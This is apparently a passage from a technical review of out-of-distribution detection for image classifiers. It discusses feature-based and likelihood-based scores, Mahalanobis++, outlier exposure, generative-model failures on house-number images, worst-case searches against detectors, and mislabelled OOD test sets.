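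The Mahalanobis distance can even emphasise the wrong directions, because it rescales each one by its spread in the training data. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 with the identity matrix, which removes this rescaling, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. Balachandran thinks this supports the explanation that the useful differences tend to lie in directions that already vary a lot, and that the rescaling shrinks them. This explanation also fits the document tests.

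### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits also have the problem of indistinguishable features. In addition, they measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to give, while the detector is supposed to determine whether any known label applies. Li and colleagues show that a network can be uncertain about an object that belongs to a known class and confident about one that doesn't.

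Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes. If a photograph contains a desk, a laptop and a coffee mug, and the network gives all three the same large logit, each gets a probability of about one third. MSP is then low even though the network has recognised everything correctly. Li and colleagues used earlier human annotations to select the ImageNet pictures with more than one valid label. The networks' uncertainty was significantly higher on these than on other ID pictures, and the detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Any threshold that catches a useful share of the OOD images will therefore cause many false alarms on these pictures.

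The energy score should be less sensitive to this, because it adds the evidence for all classes. Three equal logits of 10 give an energy score of about 11.1, while a single logit of 10 gives 10. But Li and colleagues found higher uncertainty across a variety of scores, so the individual logits are probably also lower in crowded pictures.

The opposite error occurs when an OOD picture contains strong evidence for one label. Four logit-based scores, including MSP and the energy score, separated the "striped" category of the Textures collection from ImageNet no better than chance, with both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. One plausible reason is that ImageNet includes the zebra. Stripes help the network tell a zebra from other animals, and it has never needed to learn that stripes without an animal are not a zebra.

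Some of these confident predictions may be correct, because most of the OOD collections in OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks that includes Textures, contain some ID images (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*). But the problem extends beyond stripes. Li and colleagues found that MSP missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 networks and the same three OOD collections at the usual 95% threshold.

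### The proposed remedies

Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score to test whether combining features and logits helps, since the two might fail on different inputs. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or the iNaturalist plants. ViM, which also combines features and logits, did not consistently beat the two simpler scores either. A combination can only help if the features or the logits contain information about what sets the new object apart, and neither does when the network gives a dog the features of a cat.

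#### Training on examples of foreign inputs

Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. The network also sees a collection of outliers, and training pushes it to divide its probability evenly among the $K$ known classes for each of them. The total penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\!\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x')\right]$$

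The first term is the usual classification penalty. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. With ten classes, training therefore pushes MSP towards 10% on the outliers.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a collection of small everyday photographs as outliers. Compared with ordinary training, detection improved on most of the new-class collections they tested but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They suggest that the digits are too different from the photographic outliers. The network also classified ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures less accurately, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures with a covariate shift, such as corrupted images and pictures of the same classes from other collections. The second drop matters if the classifier has to cope with blur or a new camera. The experiment used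 one small network and one set of outliers, so accuracy may fall less with other networks or outliers.

A more direct approach is to give the classifier an extra "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly placed many bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice. They attribute this to bottles resembling cups, while hamsters are closer to porcupines. However, they measured similarity by applying a language model to the class names, which is only a rough guide to how the pictures look. The word "mouse", for instance, may be close to "keyboard" because it also means a computer mouse.

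Probability theory supports the general explanation. If training uses equal numbers of ID pictures and outliers, the ideal classifier assigns an input the following probability of being ID:

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ describes the outliers used in training, which may differ from the foreign inputs that arrive later. A hamster is improbable under both distributions if neither included small pets. The training data then barely constrain $q(x)$, so the result depends on how the network happens to generalise. Cups and skyscrapers are a very narrow choice of outliers, and a larger, more varied "other" class would leave fewer such gaps. Li and colleagues accept that the approach can work if the training outliers represent the inputs the detector will receive, but consider this unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving,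 where the foreign inputs keep changing.

#### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task, and its users treat disagreement among them as a warning. Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over the parameters of one network. Both aim to separate two sources of uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\right]}_{\text{ambiguity of the input}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

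$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the average is over the parameter settings $\theta$. A picture of both a cat and a truck makes the first term on the right large because every network gives both labels some probability. The second term, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, is large if half the networks are sure of "cat" and half are sure of "truck". Using only the second term could solve the problem of pictures with several labels, since only disagreement between networks would count as a sign of a foreign input.

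Li and colleagues object that disagreement between plausible parameter settings measures a shortage of training data. As the amount of ID data grows, these settings converge and the disagreement disappears, even on inputs that are still out-of-distribution. They tested this with fixed features from an ImageNet network and a Bayesian final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection got worse and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

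The experiment supports the argument in the case of a final layer with fixed features, but the argument is weaker for whole networks. A linear layer has few parameters, and enough data determine them. Two large networks can agree on every ID input and still use different features, so they might disagree about a dog. An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members differ in this way. If every member learned to recognise cats by their fur, they will all call the dog a cat.

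#### Larger networks

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this improves detection. They compared 12 networks, the largest being a DINOv2 model pretrained on images from the internet. On ImageNet-OOD, its oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. If ID and OOD scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95% would mean missing about a quarter of OOD images at the 95% threshold. Real detectors did much worse, with four logit-based scores on this network missing between 45% and 56%. Li and colleagues closed much of the remaining gap by using OOD data to select the relevant features, as in their earlier test.

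### What better distances and broader training gain

Müller and Hein show that some of the gap can be closed without any OOD data. They examined why the Mahalanobis distance works well for some ImageNet networks and badly for others with similar accuracy. A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy missed 58.2% of NINCO images, while another transformer with 84.5% accuracy missed only 31.3%.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In the SwinV2 network, length varied far more than it would if the features followed the Gaussian distributions that the Mahalanobis distance assumes. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were ID or OOD. Suppose, for example, that features have two dimensions with equal spread in both, and the average of a class is at $(10, 0)$. An ID input at $(25, 0)$ points in the same direction as the average but is 15 away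 from it. An OOD input at $(0, 3)$ points at a right angle to the average but is only 10.4 away, so it looks more familiar.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before computing the class averages, the covariance matrix and the distances:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

In the example, the ID input now coincides with the class average, and the OOD input is 1.4 away. On NINCO, the SwinV2 network's miss rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The other transformer already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts, and its miss rate rose slightly with the change, to 35.7%. False alarms also became a little more evenly distributed across classes. At the 95% threshold, the ID images that the SwinV2 detector rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

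Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD collections. The mean FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. On NINCO, whose makers had removed ID images from it, the mean fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. ViM, the best earlier method that does not use the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.9% on the five collections.

Pretraining made an even larger difference for several networks. The table compares versions trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Each figure is the FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five collections.

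| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 61.4 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 41.7 | 33.6 | 24.3 |
| SwinV2-B | No | 62.4 | 47.9 | 40.1 |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 43.4 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | No | 59.7 | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| DeiT3-B | Yes | 55.9 | 39.8 | 32.5 |

For these networks, scaling the features lowers the miss rate of the Mahalanobis distance by 5 to 15 points. With scaled features, pretraining lowers it by a further 13 to 20 points. An engineer who can choose the network can therefore reduce misses more than one might expect from the argument about wrong questions.

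Mahalanobis++ corrects a bad fit between the features and the distance, but it cannot separate a dog from a cat if the network gives them the same features, because equal features stay equal after scaling. Its results still vary greatly with the kind of OOD input. With the pretrained SwinV2 network, it missed 1.6% of the iNaturalist plants but 62.0% of SSB-Hard, whose classes are similar to the known ones.

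Pretraining addresses the lack of features, but it can do so by training the network on the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose suddenly among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while their accuracy on ImageNet changed little. Both ImageNet-OOD and SSB-Hard, one of the five collections in the table, come from ImageNet-21k. Pretraining helps a user whose foreign inputs resemble something in the pretraining data, but it may help less with a rare industrial contaminant.

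### Whether the error is irreducible

Li and colleagues calculate irreducible error for a particular network and a particular OOD collection. The error depends on the features that the network has learned, and another network may have better ones. Li and colleagues' strongest claim concerns classifiers trained only on the known classes. It is therefore compatible with the tests of Rozumnyi and colleagues, in which vision-language models missed few of the look-alikes once they had the foreign objects' correct names. These models learned from captions about a far wider range of things, so their training encouraged features that separate a lynx from a black-footed cat.

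The correct names also do much of the oracle's work. With one known name and one negative name, the negative-label score simplifies to

$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(h(x)^\top(\hat{t} - t)/0.01\right)}$$

The picture's vector $h(x)$ affects the score only through its position along the direction $\hat{t} - t$, which runs from the known name to the foreign one. The detector is therefore a linear classifier like the oracle, except that its weights come from words instead of labelled pictures. Li and colleagues say a detector lacks information about which features are relevant, and the names supply it. When the names are wrong or too general, the detector loses most of this advantage, even though the model's features stay the same. Irrelevant features therefore seem to be a larger problem for these models than indistinguishable ones.

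Li and colleagues write that essentially all known OOD detection procedures answer the wrong question and that there is no easy fix. The success of the correct names counts against reading this too broadly, because a list of likely foreign objects is a fairly easy partial fix where someone can write one. Like the extra "other" class, the list is weak when it does not cover the objects that arrive, but nobody has to collect pictures for it. Balachandran discusses Li and colleagues' argument directly and presents the gap in the document tests as complementary to it.

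Theory also allows a less pessimistic conclusion under certain conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when a detector can learn from ID examples alone to make arbitrarily few errors. It is not enough that no input is both ID and OOD, because any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many ID distributions, and an input that lies between the examples can be ID under one distribution and OOD under another.

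Detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than some known distance $r$ from every possible ID input. The detector can then accept an input if it lies within $r$ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the ID region. If the ID region also has a known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise the number needed depends on the particular distribution.

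The nearest-neighbour score works in much the same way, which may partly explain why it detects clearly different inputs well. In the three-class network's feature space, however, dogs lie among the cats, so the detector has no gap to use. There may be a gap between the raw pixels of dog and cat pictures, but covering every possible cat picture closely enough to use it could take far more examples than anyone can collect.

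## Simple and artificial images that detectors accept

Besides mistaking similar-looking images for the training data, such as a dog for a cat, detectors also accept images that no person would confuse with it, such as a plain black rectangle. The best-known case involves generative models. These seemed a natural way to avoid the problem of missing features, because they learn the distribution of the images themselves and not just the differences between labelled classes.

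### House numbers that score higher than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the likelihood score with Glow, a type of generative model called a normalising flow. A flow converts each image $x$ by invertible steps into a vector $f(x)$ that should look like Gaussian noise. It can therefore compute the density of the image exactly:

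$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term is the density of the noise vector. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the conversion stretches the space around $x$.

They trained Glow on one dataset and computed the likelihood of images from another. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

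| Training data | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (test) | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (test) | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN (test) | 2.057 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gives a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images do not explain the result. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured an AUROC of 6.9% for a similar model, far worse than chance.

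Reversing the score would not work in general, because a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure with models trained on faces and on ImageNet, and with two other kinds of generative model. They first suspected the volume term, because it was much higher for house numbers, while the other term was slightly lower, as it should be. But when they retrained Glow so that the volume term was the same for every image, house numbers still scored higher.

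### Simple images and typical images

Simple images tend to get a high likelihood because their pixels are easy to predict from one another. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the failure to this effect. To test the link between simplicity and likelihood, they started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels to make a series of increasingly simple images, an experiment described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

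Their remedy is to compress the image with an ordinary image compressor and add the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits, to the log-likelihood:

$$S_{\text{comp}}(x) = \log_2 p(x) + L(x)$$

Suppose the compressor needs 5.0 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.5 for a house number. With Glow's likelihoods, the photograph scores 5.0 − 3.464 = 1.54 and the house number 3.5 − 2.389 = 1.11, so the photograph correctly scores higher. Serrà and colleagues report that this score matched or outperformed existing detectors on a wide range of image collections.

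The correction leaves open whether images of house numbers really are probable under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs or the model is mistaken. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the model may not be mistaken, because in many dimensions the points with the highest density can be ones that a distribution almost never produces.

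For example, in a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-density of a point is a constant minus half its squared distance from the mean. For a random sample, the squared distance averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 3072} \approx 78$, so about 95% of samples lie between 54 and 57 units from the mean. The density at the mean is about $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample, yet samples never fall near the mean because the region around it has so little volume. If the mean is a uniform grey picture, that picture has the highest density, but every sample looks like noise. A model trained on FashionMNIST behaved similarly in the 2018 experiments. It gave an entirely black image the highest density of all the inputs tested, but never generated one.

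The outer shell where the samples lie is the Gaussian's typical set. More generally, the typical set contains inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy $H$. The typicality test therefore accepts a batch of $M$ inputs only if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

The designer estimates $H$ from the training images and sets $\epsilon$ with held-out ID images. Unlike the plain likelihood score, this test also rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high. It detected the foreign images in several cases where likelihood had failed, but its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models.

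In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue that researchers should not have expected OOD data to have a lower density. Suppose ID data follow a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The OOD inputs cluster at the peak of the ID density, so even the exact ID density gives an AUROC of only $(2/\pi)\arctan(0.1)$, or about 6%. In their view, density can identify outliers, but identifying data from another distribution requires comparing two densities. The compression score makes this comparison implicitly, using $2^{-L(x)}$ in place of the OOD density.

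### The case for estimation error

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typical-set explanation because it implies that the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce house numbers. If so, no detector could perfectly separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, since some images would belong to both. They find it more plausible that the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number and that the model assigns these images high density by mistake. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

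They also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. Take sequences of 100 digits, in which each digit is 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. Typical sequences contain about 75 ones. The all-ones sequence is not typical, but it is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't justify treating the all-ones sequence as out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues make the related objection that the mean of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian is atypical when judged by its distance from the centre, but typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

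A model can generate good images and still make the mistake Zhang and colleagues describe. Suppose there are a million possible ID images, all equally probable, and 10,000 foreign images with a true probability of zero. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the foreign images, each of them has a probability of 1 in a million, while each ID image has 0.99 in a million. Every foreign image therefore scores higher than every ID image, although 99% of the images the model generates are ID. The average log-likelihood of ID images falls only from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 foreign images, wrongly assigning just 0.01% of the probability would be enough to produce the same ranking.

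The mistake has so little effect because there are far fewer foreign images than ID ones. That may also be true of house numbers, since far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one. The Glow figures allow a rough check. A model trained on house numbers needs about 6,319 bits per image, which suggests at most about $2^{6319}$ typical house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model assigns each of these images a probability of about $2^{-7339}$, so their combined probability is at most about $2^{-1020}$. This would explain why the model never generates house numbers despite assigning them high likelihood. The calculation is consistent with both explanations because it concerns the model, not the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs.

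A training experiment gives more direct support for the error explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, with an added penalty on the density of foreign images. The model learned to give those images a low density without lowering its likelihood for ID images. A model can therefore fit CIFAR-10 well without assigning a high density to house numbers. Ordinary training rewards high density on the training images but barely constrains the density in small regions elsewhere. The error explanation also gives a different reason to use the typicality test. Mistakenly high likelihoods lie far from the training average, so the test catches them whether or not typical sets are the right definition of familiar data.

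### Why every detector has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every detector does no better than chance on some OOD distributions, even if it has a perfect model of the ID data. A detector reduces each input to a single score, and many different inputs share the same score. Someone who knows the scoring function can therefore construct an OOD distribution that contains only some of the inputs with each score but produces each score as often as the ID data do. The detector then accepts the same share of OOD inputs as of ID inputs at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, it also accepts 95% of OOD inputs.

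For a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at zero, the log-density of a point depends only on its distance from the centre. Moving every point onto the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, without changing its distance, therefore produces a very different distribution with the same log-densities. The point (3, 4), for example, moves to about (3.54, 3.54). Neither the likelihood score nor the typicality test, which uses the same log-densities, can distinguish the two distributions. A detector that checked whether the coordinates were equal would catch these points, but it would miss some other distribution.

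The proof means that no detector can detect every unfamiliar input, and that two scores can be ranked only for a stated range of OOD inputs. Detectors may still work on the OOD inputs that matter in practice, because the distributions in the proof are built to defeat a particular score and may never occur. The proof is also consistent with Garov and Chaudhuri's result that detection is learnable if a known gap separates ID from OOD inputs, because that condition excludes most such distributions.

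### A worse density model can detect better

A better density model does not always make a better detector, so estimation error is not the whole problem. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, ID data follow the normal distribution $N(0,1)$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow $N(2,1)$. The model is $N(\mu,1)$, and the designer chooses $\mu$. The model fits the ID data best when $\mu = 0$, but it detects OOD data best when $\mu$ is as far below zero as possible.

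The detector scores an input by how close it is to $\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, it correctly treats large values as suspicious, but it also treats −2 as exactly as suspicious as 2, although −2 is much more likely to be ID. Moving $\mu$ down reduces this error. The AUROC is

$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}(1-\mu)\right) + \left[1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\right]\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}(1-\mu)\right)\right]$$

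| Model mean $\mu$ | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 |
| 0 (correct) | 85.5 |
| −1 | 91.9 |
| Towards −∞ | 92.1 |

The last figure is the best any detector can achieve here, because ranking by the ratio of the two densities gives the same figure. A wrong model improves detection only if its errors suit the OOD data, so the designer needs to know something about that data to choose the model.

The example depends on overlap, since every number is possible under both distributions. Zhang and colleagues had shown the same effect on images. They treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it, and briefly trained a second Glow on them. The second model fit the ID images worse (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45) but separated them better from photographs of faces (an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96%). Zhang and colleagues consider this effect an implausible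 consequence of assuming overlap. If ID and OOD inputs never overlap, a perfect density model assigns zero density to every OOD input and separates the two perfectly. Li and colleagues instead conclude that density is the wrong quantity to estimate.

Their tests on real images suggest that a better fit does not reliably bring a model closer to that ideal. They trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The models with the lowest likelihood on faces detected OOD images poorly, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the likelihood improved. Their ResNet-50 experiment is consistent with this, since the change of covariance matrix that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD also made the Gaussian model fit ImageNet worse.

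Density can also depend on details that are irrelevant to whether an input is OOD. Suppose half the ID pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog in equal numbers, and the other half show 10 breeds of cat in equal numbers. A model that learns these frequencies gives each dog breed a probability of 0.05%, 100 times lower than the 5% it gives each cat breed. If it slightly overestimates the probability of some other animal, it could rank that animal as more familiar than the dogs. Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the properties that separate ID from OOD inputs, but add that these may be hard to specify.

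### Diffusion models and densities of features

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since become the leading image generators. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods too. It proposes a likelihood ratio corrected for complexity, which performs about as well as the best detectors based on other generative models.

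Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer that had learned to generate ImageNet pictures. They scored each image by the model's diffusion loss, which measures how well the model removes noise added to the image and approximates a bound on the likelihood. The model detected the iNaturalist plants reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It often restored noisy close-ups of patterns accurately, even though it had never trained on Textures. Some of the apparent misses may be Textures images that contain ImageNet objects.

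According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as earlier likelihood scores, and some newer methods instead use the process by which the model adds noise to an image. Another approach models the density of a classifier's features instead of pixels. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on ResNet-18 features to test whether using pixels caused the problem. They also prove that likelihood is the optimal score if OOD data are spread uniformly over the space. However, images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed, and using features reintroduces the risk that the network has not learned what distinguishes a new object.

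### Blank images

Detectors built on classifiers can also fail on very simple images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) supplements the NINCO photographs with 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 synthetic images such as black, white or single-colour rectangles. Any good detector should reject these images, so a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of them.

Many detectors failed, including some of those that perform best on natural photographs. The table shows the share of images missed at the 95% threshold for the Mahalanobis score and for ViM. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

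| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | Score | Black (%) | White (%) | Grey (%) | Single colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Yes | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT | Yes | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt | No | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | No | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

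MSP missed none of these images with any of the three networks, although it was weaker than the Mahalanobis score on the NINCO photographs. With the ConvNeXt that had no extra pretraining, however, it missed 60.5% of the images in another synthetic set. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Two scores based on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of feature vectors, each failed several tests on only seven of them.

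The success of cosine similarity suggests that short feature vectors may cause these failures, as they did in Müller and Hein's tests of the Mahalanobis distance. A blank image has no edges or textures for the network to respond to, so it may well produce a short vector. If so, Mahalanobis++ should help, but an engineer would still have to test this on the particular network.

These failures matter because a broken camera or a covered lens can produce a black image. They are also easy to overlook in an average. The pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis score passed the single-colour test, missing 2.8% of the images, so it would look safe on blank images to anyone who had not tested black, white and grey separately.

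### Searching for the worst case

A fixed test set contains only the variations that someone thought to include. Yoon and colleagues instead searched for the foreign images that each detector would accept most confidently. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they took house numbers and varied them in three ways: by shifting, rotating or stretching them, by changing their colours, and by generating new ones with StyleGAN2, an image generator. Each variation has a few adjustable settings $z$, which produce an image $g(z)$. The search draws settings with a probability that increases with the detector's score:

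$$p(z) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{S(g(z))}{T}\right)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Each run took 2,000 random steps and kept the highest-scoring image it visited. The method sometimes accepts a step to a lower score, so it is less likely to get stuck than a search that only accepts steps to higher scores. It needs only the detector's scores.

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for ordinary house numbers and for the worst cases. CSI combines several scores from a network that learned its features without labels.

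| Detector | Ordinary | Shifted or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 6.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

By 2022, house numbers were no longer a hard test for the best detectors, and eleven detectors in the study had an AUROC above 93% on ordinary house-number images. All eleven did notably worse in some of the searches. For three of them, the search found a generated house number that the detector scored as more familiar than all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

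The accepted images show what each detector relies on. Glow, PixelCNN++ and an autoencoder that scores images by reconstruction error accepted, with high confidence, very blurred images in which large areas had nearly the same colour. The Mahalanobis detector was biased by colour and accepted pink and cyan images, even though its designers had tuned it on some images of house numbers. CSI was robust to changes in colour and position, probably because its training included similar changes, but its AUROC fell to 48.4% on generated faces. Detectors trained to withstand tiny changes to individual pixels often failed when the whole image was shifted or stretched.

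These figures come from a deliberate search through thousands of variants, so they are a poor guide to how often a detector would fail by chance. They are more relevant where someone might try to deceive the detector, or where the camera and lighting vary in ways the test set does not cover. Yoon and colleagues also found that detectors of different designs often had different weaknesses; for instance, outlier exposure and CSI each caught the other's worst cases. Running both and rejecting any input that either one flags would therefore catch some of the inputs that a single detector misses, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

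## Unclear and wrong labels

A measured miss rate depends on the labels of the test images as well as on the detector. If an image in an OOD test set shows an object the classifier knows, a detector is right to accept it, but the test counts this as a miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this fault, called ID contamination, was common when they checked existing test sets before building NINCO. They drew 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet and searched them for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no such object, even in the background. They set aside the images they could not decide on, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

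| OOD test set | Contents | Images showing a known object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes from 50 categories | 59.5 |
| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist | 57.0 |
| SSB-Easy | ImageNet-21k classes far from the known ones in meaning | 53.4 |
| SSB-Hard | ImageNet-21k classes close to the known ones in meaning | 41.6 |
| Textures | Close-ups of patterns and surfaces | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k images that a ResNet-50 confidently gave a known label | 20.2 |
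| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers marked as OOD | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 |

With 400 images, the sampling error is about ±5 points for Places and ±1.5 points for the plants. Results on the plants are therefore fairly reliable, but miss rates on Places and Species count many correct acceptances as misses.

### How known objects get into OOD test sets

Some contamination comes from overlapping classes. The Places test set contains 50 scene categories that were believed to be absent from ImageNet. ImageNet has no "hayfield" class, but it does have "hay", which every hayfield contains. Similarly, "cornfield" overlaps with "corn", and most pictures in "underwater" show a coral reef or a scuba diver, which are both ImageNet classes. The Species dataset contains species that are missing from ImageNet-21k, but its largest group is fungi, and ImageNet has a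 "mushroom" class.

Comparing class names will not reveal these overlaps, and the hierarchy of WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its classes, does not reveal all of them. In WordNet, "police dog" is neither a broader nor a narrower term for any other class of dog, but most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds.

Other known objects appear in the images by accident. "Sky" is a foreign category, but a picture of the sky may contain a plane. A picture of a table knife often includes a plate, and images in the "striped" category of Textures often show a zebra's stripes. Removing whole categories does little to remove such objects. Earlier researchers had dropped four overlapping categories from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20.0% of the remaining images.

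Choosing difficult images for a test set can increase the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-O consists of images that were labelled as outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes but that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. Selecting images this way picks up those that fooled the network, but also those that do show an object from one of the classes and are therefore wrongly labelled as out-of-distribution.

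### How a better model gets a worse result

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare a vision transformer with the weaker ResNet-50 on the same contaminated images. Both use MSP, and for both the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images happens to be a probability of 38%. One photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. The transformer recognises the pole with a probability above 38%, so the detector accepts the image and the test counts a miss. The ResNet-50 does not clearly recognise anything, so its highest probability stays below the threshold. The detector therefore rejects the image, which the test counts as a success.

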